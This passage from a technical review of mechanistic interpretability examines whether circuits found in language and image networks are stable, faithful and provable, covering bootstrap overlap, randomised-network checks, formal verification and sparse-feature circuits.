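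Many of the IOI prompts on which the circuit did worst involve a kiss or a necklace, and it also did badly on these objects when the researchers grouped all the pairs by object. The researchers suggest that parts of the network outside the circuit become active only when a romantic object appears. But they did not look inside the network to check this, and four of the ten worst mixed pairs involve a basketball.

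The corrupted prompts are another possible cause. In three of the five worst matched IOI cases, the corrupted prompt begins with the wrong name, so the ablated remainder may have supplied that name. Similarly, seven of the documentation circuit's ten worst mixed pairs share a single corrupted prompt, which has a parameter named "file", and the circuit answered "file" every time. These failures are still evidence against the boundary, because the excluded connections could not push the output towards a particular answer if they played no part in the task.

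Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also worked out how many samples such a test needs. To bound the p-th percentile of the divergence, draw n independent pairs, sort their divergences from low to high, and take the one at rank r = ⌈(p + ε)n⌉, where ε is a safety margin. This value is at least as large as the true percentile with probability

F(r − 1; n, p),

where F is the cumulative binomial distribution, here the chance that at most r − 1 of the n draws fall below the true percentile. For the 99th percentile and a margin of half a percentage point, 1,049 draws give 95% confidence, and the bound is the sixth-largest divergence. Sampling cannot bound the maximum in this way. That would take a proof covering every input.

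### Finding the circuit again

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate. Each edge has an effect on each pair of clean and corrupted prompts. A search uses a limited sample to estimate each edge's average effect over all prompts of a given kind, then applies a selection rule such as a cutoff.

For IOI and Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, the exact effect of each edge varied from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation that was often about half of the mean. EAP's estimates of these effects varied more, and their standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

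This spread doesn't necessarily make the averages unreliable, because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size. But even a small error can change which edges pass a cutoff. Suppose an edge has a true average effect of 1.05 with a standard deviation of 1, and the search keeps edges whose measured average is above 1. With 100 prompts, the standard error is 0.1, so the search keeps the edge about 69% of the time, and searches on two independent samples disagree about it 43% of the time. The search would almost never drop an edge with an average effect of 2. A circuit with many edges near the cutoff will therefore change from sample to sample even if its strongest edges don't.

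Méloux and colleagues measured this instability with the bootstrap, a standard way to imitate new samples. They made 100 datasets by drawing prompts from the original one with replacement, so some prompts appeared several times and others not at all, and ran EAP-IG on each dataset. The table gives the average overlap between pairs of the resulting circuits, with the circuit error in brackets. The circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the network's.

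| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.67 (0.11) | 0.39 (0.66) | 0.34 (0.69) |
| Greater-Than | Not reported | 0.42 (0.21) | 0.33 (0.21) |
| Subject–verb agreement | 1.00 (0.08) | 0.66 (0.80) | 0.69 (0.75) |

Méloux and colleagues conclude that stability gets worse in larger models, but several of these circuits are poor to begin with. In a related comparison, EAP-IG returned only seven edges for IOI in each Llama model, and the Llama circuits in the table give a different answer from the full model on about two-thirds of IOI prompts. The instability of such poor circuits is weak evidence about whether a good circuit would be stable. The agreement circuit in GPT-2 small has perfect overlap, but this is no more informative, since the circuit seems to have consisted of one edge. The most useful result is for IOI in GPT-2 small, where circuits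 of 20 edges have an overlap of 0.67, meaning they share about 16 edges.

Averaged over models and tasks, the overlap was 0.56 under the bootstrap, 0.79 with freshly generated datasets and 0.80 with paraphrased prompts. Méloux and colleagues take this as a sign that the general mechanism is more stable under rewording than under sampling noise. This interpretation is hard to accept, because the bootstrap is supposed to imitate fresh samples and should give results similar to theirs. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, however, the circuit error was 0.66 under the bootstrap and 0.15 with fresh datasets. Something besides the sampling probably differed between the experiments.

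Changing the search settings can matter even more. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two versions of EAP-IG found Greater-Than circuits with errors of 0.19 and 0.20 but an overlap of only 0.086. For the same task in GPT-2 small, varying the data and several settings at once produced 330 circuits. Only 464 of the network's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them. Of these, 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits and seven in more than 80%. The searches therefore repeatedly found a small core within a wider region, but the circuit's boundary varied between them.

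Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report the average overlap and the variation in circuit error over at least 100 bootstrap samples, disclose any dependence on settings, and vary the strength of the corruption. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum overlap for calling a circuit stable. In their own bootstrap results, only the one-edge circuit reaches 0.8, so researchers need to report the overlap alongside the circuit's size and error. Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the edges that appear in most runs, which should remove some of the noise near the cutoff.

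### Would a random network give the same result?

A repeatable finding can still be an artefact of the method. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparently active brain regions because they had deliberately not corrected for the number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), also from Méloux's group, proposes an equivalent check for neural networks:

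1. Run the interpretability method on the trained network and record how well the explanation fits, T.
2. Replace the network's weights with random ones, run the whole method again, and record the fit.
3. Repeat the second step B times, and compute

p = (1 + the number of random networks whose fit is at least T) / (B + 1).

If none of 20 random networks does as well as the trained one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. This test searches for the best circuit in each random network, which has learned nothing, whereas the tests by Shi and colleagues compare a circuit with random circuits in the same trained network.

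The published experiments apply the check to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read some property from a network's activations. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than random guessing at every layer of the language model BERT, but the researchers could not statistically distinguish the results at any layer from those of 100 randomised copies of the model. Probes for parts of speech passed the check only at the middle layers. Much of the information was already present in the representations of the words and was still there after passing through random layers.

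These experiments don't show how often published circuits would fail, although Méloux and colleagues found explanations even for random toy networks in their earlier exhaustive study. Testing circuits would also require a suitable measure of fit. A random network's logits don't systematically favour "Mary" over "John", so the logit difference is close to zero and the usual faithfulness ratio becomes erratic. Measuring how closely the circuit reproduces the random network's own outputs would avoid this. Researchers can also randomise a single block or use a partly trained network, which tests more narrowly what training contributed. Passing any of these tests rules out one kind of false discovery, but many different circuits in the trained network might pass.

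### Several mechanisms under one label

Circuits may also differ because the prompts differ. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao first tested whether a search would reveal that its prompts came from two unrelated tasks. The tasks were addition and entity binding, in which the model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box. Each circuit contained 5% of the edges in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

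| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixture gave a single circuit that scored well on both tasks, although neither of the separate circuits worked on the other task. Of its edges, 28% belonged to both separate circuits, 15% only to the addition circuit and 55% only to the entity-binding circuit. A high faithfulness score therefore doesn't show that a circuit is one mechanism. The effect did not appear in two of nine task pairs when Rai and colleagues used EAP instead of EAP-IG.

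They then looked for the same problem within a task, by writing 32 variants of four tasks and testing each circuit on related variants. A transfer failed if the circuit scored worse than the target variant's own circuit by more than the noise in the scores. Besides the 43 pairs in which both circuits transferred, there were 86 in which only one did and 7 in which neither did. For IOI, the counts were 3, 14 and 4. These are some of the scores for GPT-2 small:

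| Circuit found on | "Mary and John", John gives | "John and Mary", John gives | "Person X" and "Person Y" | Three people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary and John", John gives | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| "John and Mary", John gives | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| "Person X" and "Person Y" | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Three people | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.56 |

Transfer in only one direction is weak evidence of different mechanisms. On prompts with three people, the circuit found on "John and Mary" prompts scores 0.68, while the circuit found on the three-person prompts themselves scores 0.56. The "John and Mary" circuit also does better on passive sentences than the circuit found on them, 0.85 against 0.52. The search evidently doesn't always find the best circuit for the prompts it is run on, so a failed transfer may only mean that one circuit is less complete. GPT-2 small also gets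 only 61% of the three-person prompts right, which makes any circuit for them harder to assess.

The change from names to letters gives stronger evidence, because transfer failed in both directions in all three models tested. In GPT-2 small, the name circuit fell 27 points short on letter prompts and the letter circuit fell 13 points short on name prompts, compared with a noise level of 4 points. The two circuits overlapped by 0.30, while circuits from separate halves of the same variant overlapped by 0.58. One possible reason for the difference is that the letter prompts end in "Person", which has already appeared before each letter, so the model may use a different copying route.

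Rai and colleagues estimated the noise level by resampling the test prompts while keeping the circuit fixed. Their estimate therefore leaves out the change in score from finding the circuit again on new prompts, which the bootstrap results suggest could be substantial. Some of the smaller failures might disappear if the estimate included it.

They propose grouping the prompts before searching for circuits. They score every edge on each prompt, cluster prompts with similar scores, and find a circuit for each cluster. In all seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, this put the two variants mostly into different clusters without using their labels. The resulting circuits succeeded on clearly separate sets of prompts in four of those seven pairs, compared with two for circuits found from random groups. For the other pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping, so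 it seems to detect only the clearest differences.

### A circuit for each prompt

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace a separate circuit for each prompt instead of averaging over prompts. Their method, ACC++, starts with the components that directly affect the answer. For each attention head among them, it splits the head's input into signals, each of which is one earlier component's output along one direction. To find out why the head attends to a particular token, it removes the most influential signals until the head's attention to that token falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges of the circuit, and the method repeats the process for the heads that produced them. It needs only one run of the network on one prompt and no corrupted input. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the circuits averaged 85 components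 and 154 edges.

The circuits fell into clear families, which depended on the order of the names in GPT-2 small and on smaller differences in wording in Pythia-160M. Franco and colleagues report that heads receive different signals in different families, which correspond to different ways of identifying the right name. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already found subtle differences between the two name orders in GPT-2 small. The transfer scores also fit this, since the "Mary and John" circuit does much worse on "John and Mary" prompts than the circuit for those prompts does.

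Franco and colleagues compared circuits for IOI prompts in four languages. The circuits shared many components, but the signals between them were often specific to a language. A list of heads could therefore stay the same across prompts while the information passed between the heads changes. However, the method explains only where heads attend, not the whole computation. Two different signals may direct a head to the same name, so that the circuits differ before that head but match from there on. Whether these count as two mechanisms or as one mechanism with two inputs depends on how much of the computation the explanation is meant to cover.

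### Noise, different mechanisms or redundancy?

A large spread in edge effects does not by itself show why circuits are unstable. Suppose an edge has an effect of exactly 3 on every "Mary and John" prompt and exactly 1 on every "John and Mary" prompt. Over an equal mixture, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, and this spread comes entirely from the type of prompt, not from randomness. The ratio of standard deviation to mean is one half, about the same as Méloux and colleagues found for exact effects. A researcher can sort the prompts by type and check whether the spread within each type is much smaller than the overall spread, which would mean that prompt type explains most of the variation.

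Different causes also predict different results in further tests:

| Cause of the variation | Many more prompts of one type | Each circuit tried on the other's prompts | One circuit ablated in the intact network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the search | The circuits converge | Both work | The behaviour suffers, whichever circuit is ablated |
| Different mechanisms for different prompts | The circuits converge within each type | Each works mainly on its own type | The behaviour suffers mainly on that circuit's type |
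| Redundant mechanisms | Different search methods or random starts can still give different circuits | Both work | The behaviour survives until both circuits are ablated |

If the circuits do not converge but ablating either one destroys the behaviour, they are probably partial descriptions of one mechanism, like circuits A and B for IOI. The causes can also occur together. For example, when a dataset mixes two types of prompt, a new sample changes their proportions slightly, which can push edges that matter for only one type above or below the cutoff.

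When several circuits are equally faithful because a network has redundant parts, more data can't show which one is right, but the right intervention sometimes can. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with an OR gate whose two inputs, A and B, both copy the network's own input, which is 0 or 1. Either node alone is a perfectly faithful circuit, so choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie. But if a researcher sets A to 1 when the network's input is 0, the network outputs 1, while the circuit containing only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit containing only A. Only the circuit with both nodes predicts every result. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits.

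Existing results cover only parts of the table. The bootstrap keeps each dataset at its original size, so it can't show whether circuits would converge with more prompts, and Méloux and colleagues accept that the instability they measured may come partly from limited samples. Transfer tests helped Makou and colleagues rule out separate mechanisms for rare and common words, because edges that looked specialised worked for both. For names and letters, the same kind of test suggests separate mechanisms, but it should be paired with an ablation. A researcher could remove the edges found only in the name circuit from the intact network, then restore them and remove those found only in the letter circuit. If each removal mainly damaged performance on its own type of prompt, noise in the search would no longer be a plausible explanation for the difference between the circuits.

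## Can the stability of a cut be proved?

Most of the tests so far rely on samples, which cannot bound how much a circuit differs from the network in the worst case. A proof can, because it covers every member of a stated set, such as every image within a small distance of a given one, or every way of changing five prompts in a dataset. It does not cover anything outside that set.

*Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (2026) shows why examples of inputs and outputs are a poor substitute for a proof. It constructs a logic circuit that recognises correct addition, along with many faulty versions, each of which fails on a different block of inputs. Ruling out every faulty version requires at least one example from each block, which can mean exponentially many examples. A proof can avoid this by using the network's weights. Statistical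 guarantees fall between examples and proofs. For example, *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives error margins that remain valid when researchers keep testing and revising their candidate circuits, but these margins apply to estimates and are not worst-case bounds.

### Certifying how a circuit behaves

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that a circuit stays close to the network over a continuous range of inputs. They start from a few inputs and let Z contain every input whose values each lie within ε of the corresponding values in one of them. Let f_M(z) be the network's output on z, and f_C(z; a) the circuit's output when the remainder's activations have the values a. The circuit is input-robust if

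‖f_C(z; a) − f_M(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z,

where δ is the largest difference the researcher will tolerate. The values a stay fixed, and in the experiments they are zeros.

To check this, Hadad and colleagues join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and pass it to a program called a neural-network verifier. Sharing the input allows a tighter bound on how much the two outputs differ. Suppose the network computes 3x + 0.2·ReLU(x − 0.5), the circuit computes 3x, and x can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. Considered separately, the network's output lies between 1.2 and 1.82 and the circuit's between 1.2 and 1.8, which shows only that they differ by at most 0.62. With a shared input, the two 3x terms cancel, leaving a difference of 0.2·ReLU(x − 0.5), which is at most 0.02.

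In a real network, the verifier encloses each nonlinear function between simpler bounds and carries these through the layers. If the resulting bounds are too loose to settle the question, it splits the problem into cases and tries again. The number of cases can grow exponentially, so Hadad and colleagues stop each query after 45 seconds. A query that runs out of time is left unresolved.

A second guarantee covers a range of values for the remainder. A circuit is patching-robust if, for each of the original inputs x,

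‖f_C(x; a) − f_M(x)‖ ≤ δ for every a in H(Z),

where H(Z) contains every set of activations that the remainder takes on some input in Z. This partly answers the objection that a circuit's score depends on the replacement, although the researcher still has to choose Z.

The search tests parts for removal one at a time, as ACDC does. Hadad and colleagues compared a version that checks the circuit on the original inputs with one that requires a proof for all of Z. They used four small image networks, whose parts were neurons or filters (units that each detect one pattern across an image). Each circuit came from three images, usually of the same class.

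| Images | Parts in the network | Parts kept, checked on samples | Parts kept, with proof | Sample-based circuits that hold on all of Z | Average time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
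| TaxiNet (runways) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

The circuits found with proof all hold on the whole of Z by construction. It is more informative that most of the sample-based circuits fail, although they are only slightly smaller. Circuits found with zeros or means in the remainder did somewhat better when the researchers varied the remainder's values, and 33% to 63% of them held. However, the patching-robust circuits for CIFAR-10 kept nearly all the filters, about 66 of 72.

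For MNIST and CIFAR-10, these guarantees don't ensure that a circuit gives the right answer, because they only keep the right class's logit within δ = 2 of the network's. If the network gives the right class a logit of 5 and the runner-up 4, a circuit that gives them 3 and 4 is within the tolerance but answers wrongly. When Hadad and colleagues instead required MNIST circuits to keep the right digit ahead of the runner-up by at least half the usual margin, 73% of the sample-based circuits passed. Many of the original failures may therefore reflect a change in the size of the right class's logit more than a change in the answer.

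The range of inputs is also small. For MNIST, ε was 0.01. Raising it to 0.05 increased the average size of the proved circuits to about 29 of the 34 neurons. A boundary that holds for a wider range of inputs may exclude too few neurons to be a useful explanation.

### Four meanings of "minimal"

Hadad and colleagues also distinguish four kinds of minimal circuit. Their example network takes two inputs, p and q, each 0 or 1, and combines the outputs of six parts by XOR. Part v₁ outputs q, v₂ and v₃ both output p, v₄ and v₅ both output "p XOR q", and v₆ always outputs 0. Equal outputs cancel in pairs under XOR, so the network outputs q. A circuit is faithful here if it outputs q for all four combinations of inputs.

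| Kind of minimality | What it requires of a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is at least one part whose removal breaks it | All six parts |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any set of parts breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | v₁ |

The locally minimal circuit shows why testing parts one at a time can mislead. Removing v₂ or v₃ alone breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves v₁, which is sufficient by itself.

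A search that removes one part at a time can get stuck at such a circuit. It always reaches a subset-minimal one if the criterion is monotonic, meaning that adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The criterion is not monotonic for the XOR network, since v₁ alone is faithful but v₁ with v₂ is not. Hadad and colleagues prove that their criterion is monotonic if the guarantee covers variation in the input and the remainder together, and the remainder's range includes both the inputs' range and any mixture of activations from different inputs. Adding a part to the circuit then replaces a freely varying value with one the proof already covers.

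The condition about mixtures is demanding because mixing activations from two images, like swapping them, often creates a state that no single image produces. A researcher can widen the range to include these mixtures, but the circuit must then withstand states that never occur in ordinary use.

When the criterion is monotonic, one can also prove that no smaller circuit exists. Suppose that removing part A breaks the network's behaviour, and so does removing B and C together. Every faithful circuit must then contain A and at least one of B and C, so it needs at least two parts. For an MNIST network, Hadad and colleagues collected sets of up to three parts whose removal breaks the behaviour, then computed the smallest number of parts needed to include at least one from each set. Some of the circuits they had found were this size.

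### Certifying the search

A proof about one circuit doesn't show whether another sample of data would have led to a different circuit. This often happened when Méloux and colleagues resampled their prompts. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by certifying the search. The method works with any search program. It deletes each example from the dataset with probability p, runs the search on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. It certifies a part as inside the circuit if the part appears in more than a share τ of the results, and as outside if the part is absent from more than τ. It abstains on all other parts and leaves them out of the circuit.

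The guarantee concerns edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example. For images, Anani and colleagues used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95. Suppose someone replaces one image. In 60% of the runs, the method deletes that image anyway, so the old and new datasets leave the same images and give the same circuit. The replacement can affect only the other 40% of runs. A part that appeared in 95% of the results must therefore still appear in at least 55%, which is a majority. With two replacements, the method deletes both images in only 36% of runs, and the guaranteed share falls to 31%. The certificate therefore covers one edit. In general, r edits leave a part in the majority if τ − (1 − pʳ) is at least one half, which gives

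r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋.

This proves slightly less than Anani and colleagues claim. Their theorem states that every certified decision stays the same after up to r edits, but the proof shows only that the majority decision can't reverse. A part whose majority drops from 95% to 55% still has a majority but no longer passes the threshold, so the method would leave it out of the new circuit. The proof does show that if a part is certified as inside the circuit for one dataset, it can't be certified as outside it for another dataset within r edits.

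Higher deletion rates allow more edits but leave the search with less data. For Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, p = 0.99 and τ = 0.90 give r = 50, half of the 100 prompts. But each run keeps only one prompt on average, and independent deletions would leave about 37% of runs with none. A part can't appear in 90% of all results unless it appears in most of the results from empty datasets, so the certificate depends heavily on what the program returns when it has no data.

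The table compares certified circuits with circuits found by running the same search once, each at the size where it was most accurate. The search was EAP-IG for GPT-2 small and a ranking of channels by relevance for the image network ResNet-101.

| Test | Accuracy: whole network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit | Size: ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 78% | 83% | 95% | 70% | 34% |
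| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen to fool classifiers) | 7% | 60% | 94% | 40% | 34% |
| IOI | 100% | 100% | 100% | 30% | 13% |
| Greater-Than | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4% | 1% |

The language results are more convincing than the image results. Certification removed more than half of the edges without lowering accuracy, although Anani and colleagues chose the best settings for each task. In the image tests, they derived each circuit from photographs of one class and tested it only on photographs of that class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. On ImageNet-A, the certified circuits are right 94% of the time and the network only 7%, so the circuits poorly describe what the network does with those photographs.

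Part of the improvement comes from combining many runs. On images, circuits made of every part that appeared in more than half of the runs also outperformed the ordinary ones. The certified circuits did even better, so the stricter threshold helps too, probably by removing parts that depend on a few unusual images.

The two certificates cover different failures. Hadad and colleagues prove that a particular circuit behaves like the network near certain inputs, but three other images of the same digit might lead to a different circuit. Anani and colleagues prove that a circuit's membership is stable when the data change, but a stable circuit can still be unfaithful. Their certificate also doesn't cover a change in the scoring method or in the number of edges to keep, either of which can change the boundary substantially.

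### Allowing for the worst the remainder can do

Both approaches still compare the network with a circuit after replacing the rest of the network. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) leaves the whole network in place and proves a lower bound on its accuracy. An interpretation helps to shorten the proof, which would otherwise have to check every input. The proof must assume that whatever the interpretation doesn't explain harms accuracy as much as it could. The paper calls this worst-case assumption "pessimal ablation". If the interpretation is wrong, the bound will be weak but still true.

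A small invented example shows how such a bound works. In a model made only of attention heads, a circuit contributes at least 2 to the logit difference on every prompt in some set. Ten other heads in the last layer form the remainder, and the model's weights limit the vector that each can write to a length of 0.5. To get a head's effect on the logit difference, one takes the dot product of that vector with a fixed vector, here of length 0.3. A dot product can't be larger than the product of the two lengths, so each head can lower the logit difference by at most 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Therefore

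logit difference ≥ 2 − 10 × 0.15 = 0.5,

and the model always prefers the right name. With 14 such heads, the bound would be 2 − 2.1 = −0.1, and the proof would fail even though the circuit is the same.

The actual total may be far below the worst case. If the ten heads pushed in random directions by 0.15 each, their total would typically be about 0.15 × √10 = 0.47, not 1.5. But the proof can't assume a smaller total without a reason, which the researcher can find by understanding some of the excluded heads. If the researcher can show that six of them never contribute more than 0.02 each, the worst-case total falls to 4 × 0.15 + 6 × 0.02 = 0.72 and the bound rises to 1.28.

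If the circuit's contribution varies across prompts, the same calculation gives a lower bound on accuracy. With the original ten heads, we can prove that the model is right only on prompts where the circuit contributes more than 1.5. If that holds for 80% of prompts, the proven bound is 80%, even if the model is right on all of them.

Gross and colleagues applied the idea to 151 small transformers, each with one attention head, that take four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies what it attends to.

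| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with up to three different numbers, and assume the worst order | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the interpretation and avoid checking triples | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a method for separating large and small sources of variation | 2 million | 34.9% |

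An ordinary ablation would not have revealed part of this difficulty. The model's attention depends very slightly on the order of the numbers, and setting that dependence to zero left the average accuracy at 99.9%. By the usual standard, the dependence belongs in the remainder, but a short proof has to allow for the worst combined effect that it and the other small terms could have.

With proofs of similar length, the bounds were tighter for models whose attention was closer to the simple description. The bound is therefore a way to compare explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) uses it to choose between rival explanations of networks that learn an operation from abstract algebra. Its own explanation gave tighter bounds with shorter proofs than the earlier explanations did.

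Depth makes the problem much worse, because each layer can enlarge the errors of the layers before it. In *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the bound on the error after layer l has the form

εₗ = Kₗ εₗ₋₁ + eₗ,

where eₗ is the new error at that layer and Kₗ is the most by which the layer can stretch a difference between two inputs. If every layer adds an error of 0.1 and can double what it receives, the bound is 0.1 after one layer, 0.3 after two and 1.5 after four. After twelve layers it is about 410, which is useless for a logit difference of 3. Gross and colleagues had the same difficulty within a single layer. When they simplified several matrices separately, the worst combination of the small errors was orders of magnitude larger than the real error. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* obtains a meaningful bound within one MLP layer of a language model with 33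 million parameters, but not for the model as a whole.

### What a proof leaves open

None of these guarantees shows that a circuit is the only right one. The XOR network has exactly five subset-minimal circuits: v₁ alone, and the four pairs that combine v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅. All five are perfectly faithful on every possible input, yet v₁ shares no part with the other four. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) likewise notes that the work of Gross and Hadad certifies behaviour without supplying a unique true circuit.

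A cut still depends on the threshold even when the measurement is exact. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) looks for the smallest set of units that can switch a recurrent network's answer when their activations are replaced with those from another input, and checks all 512 combinations in its test. Between two stages of one network's training, the smallest set shrank from four units to three because the best set of three crossed the required success rate of 90%, although the network's accuracy was 100% at both stages.

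A proof also doesn't show what the parts of a circuit mean. We can know that 16 neurons reproduce a digit classifier to within 2 logits without knowing what any of them detects. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) goes further by using a solver to either prove that a circuit makes the same decisions as a short symbolic program on every input in a stated domain or find a counterexample. But it reports that approaches based on discovering circuits failed. Its constructive alternative installs a program as the circuit's attention mechanism, which changes the network to make it verifiable. Even if a circuit and a program made all the same decisions, they might reach them by different steps.

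Scale is the most practical limit. The networks that Hadad and colleagues verified have at most 72 parts at the level they studied. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a larger network, GPT-2 small, but their fully analytical results concern attention in the first layer. They tested two of the duplicate token heads from the IOI circuit on 60 prompts to see whether each would keep attending most to the same token after any small change to the input vectors. They could certify this on every prompt for head 0.10, but on only one for head 0.1. Since a verifier's bounds can be loose, a missing certificate doesn't prove that the head's attention would move. For deeper layers, they used error estimates from samples with a safety margin, which provide weaker evidence than a proof.

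For text, the largest change that Zhang and colleagues tested was about 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the certified region contains no sentence except the original. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, include other sentences in their regions by allowing synonyms for each word. They compare GPT-2 with a substitute network trained to express its activations as recognisable features. Verifiers can't yet follow such a region through a whole language model, so Ladner and Althoff construct a new one at each layer. At layer 6, even after retraining the substitute to make it easier to verify, they could prove for only two or three of its twenty most active features that the feature would remain in the top twenty. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the sentences when a synonym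 replaced a single word.

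## Do features, sparse weights or weight decompositions give a less arbitrary cut?

Most of the circuits so far are made of heads, MLP blocks and neurons, which are parts that engineers chose when they designed the network. Training doesn't necessarily give each part a single function. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and using each neuron for many concepts. If so, a boundary between neurons splits many concepts, which would help explain why small changes in method move the boundary.

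Researchers have responded by learning features from the network's activations, training networks with sparse weights so that they are easier to take apart, and decomposing the weights of existing networks. Others have argued that neurons are better units than people thought. Each approach leaves something different unexplained.

### Features and error nodes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small auxiliary network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, called features, from a large dictionary. *What Is the Functional Role of SAE Errors?* gives the decomposition as

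a = Σ xᵢdᵢ + ε,

where a is the activation, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and xᵢ is how active that feature is, which is zero for most features on any one prompt. The error ε is whatever the features fail to reproduce. If the activation is (3, 4) and the features add up to (2.9, 3.6), then ε is (0.1, 0.4).

In a feature circuit, the features are nodes, and so is the error. An error node has no description, and its content changes from prompt to prompt, but the network may still depend on it. In the standard evaluation, which Marks and colleagues introduced in 2024, an error node joins the circuit if its score passes the threshold used for features. A circuit can therefore have an unexplained part inside its boundary. Feature circuits can also be very large. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* notes that Marks and colleagues' circuits needed thousands of nodes and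 hundreds of thousands of edges.

An SAE describes an activation but not the computation that produced it. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes transcoders, which imitate an MLP block by predicting its output from its input through a layer of sparse features. Anthropic extended this to cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing all the MLP blocks with transcoders gives a replacement model, in which researchers can study features instead of neurons.

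Anthropic's attribution graphs use a version of the replacement model built for a single prompt. It takes the attention patterns and the normalisation factors from the original model's run and holds them fixed, and it adds an error node wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP output. The input to each feature is then a plain sum, so the strength of an edge is

strength(s → t) = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t on this prompt).

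The researcher traces these strengths back from the predicted token and drops the nodes with little influence. Before pruning, the replacement model exactly matches the original's output, but this is not evidence for the features, because the error nodes supply whatever the features leave out. The method also holds attention patterns fixed, so it doesn't explain why a head attended where it did.

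Two scores measure how much of the graph runs through error nodes. Both scale the absolute strengths of each node's inputs so that they add up to 1. Suppose the output gets 0.8 of its input from a feature F and 0.2 from an error node, and F gets half of its input from the prompt's tokens and half from another error node.

- The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the tokens. Here it is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%.
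- The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from features or tokens, weighted by the node's influence on the output. The output has a weight of 1 and F has a weight of 0.8, so the score is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / 1.8 = 67%.

The second score is more lenient because it counts a step that the features explain even if an earlier step came from an error. Despite its name, it doesn't test completeness in Wang and colleagues' sense, because it doesn't involve ablating the original model.

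### Can a transcoder take a shortcut?

A graph of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, researchers change a feature's activation in the original model and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) reports such a test on Gemma-2-2B, which has memorised the MIT software licence and continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". Using per-layer transcoders, whose features write to only one layer, the researchers found features that respond to lists of present-tense verbs and promote another such verb. Steering these features against their usual direction changed the prediction to "selling". Steering had a similar effect on an invented licence, so the features are not specific to the memorised text. They were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with lists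 of verbs and on none of 20 controls.

The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to these features. Its graph ran almost directly from the tokens to the answer, as if the model were looking the phrase up in a table. The per-layer graph showed general grammar with a small correction for the memorised text. The two graphs would lead a researcher to predict different behaviour on an altered licence.

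To find out whether a cross-layer transcoder can be wrong in this way, the researchers built a two-layer network by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is +1 or −1. Four neurons in the first layer detect the ways in which a pair can differ:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1).

One neuron in the second layer combines them:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1).

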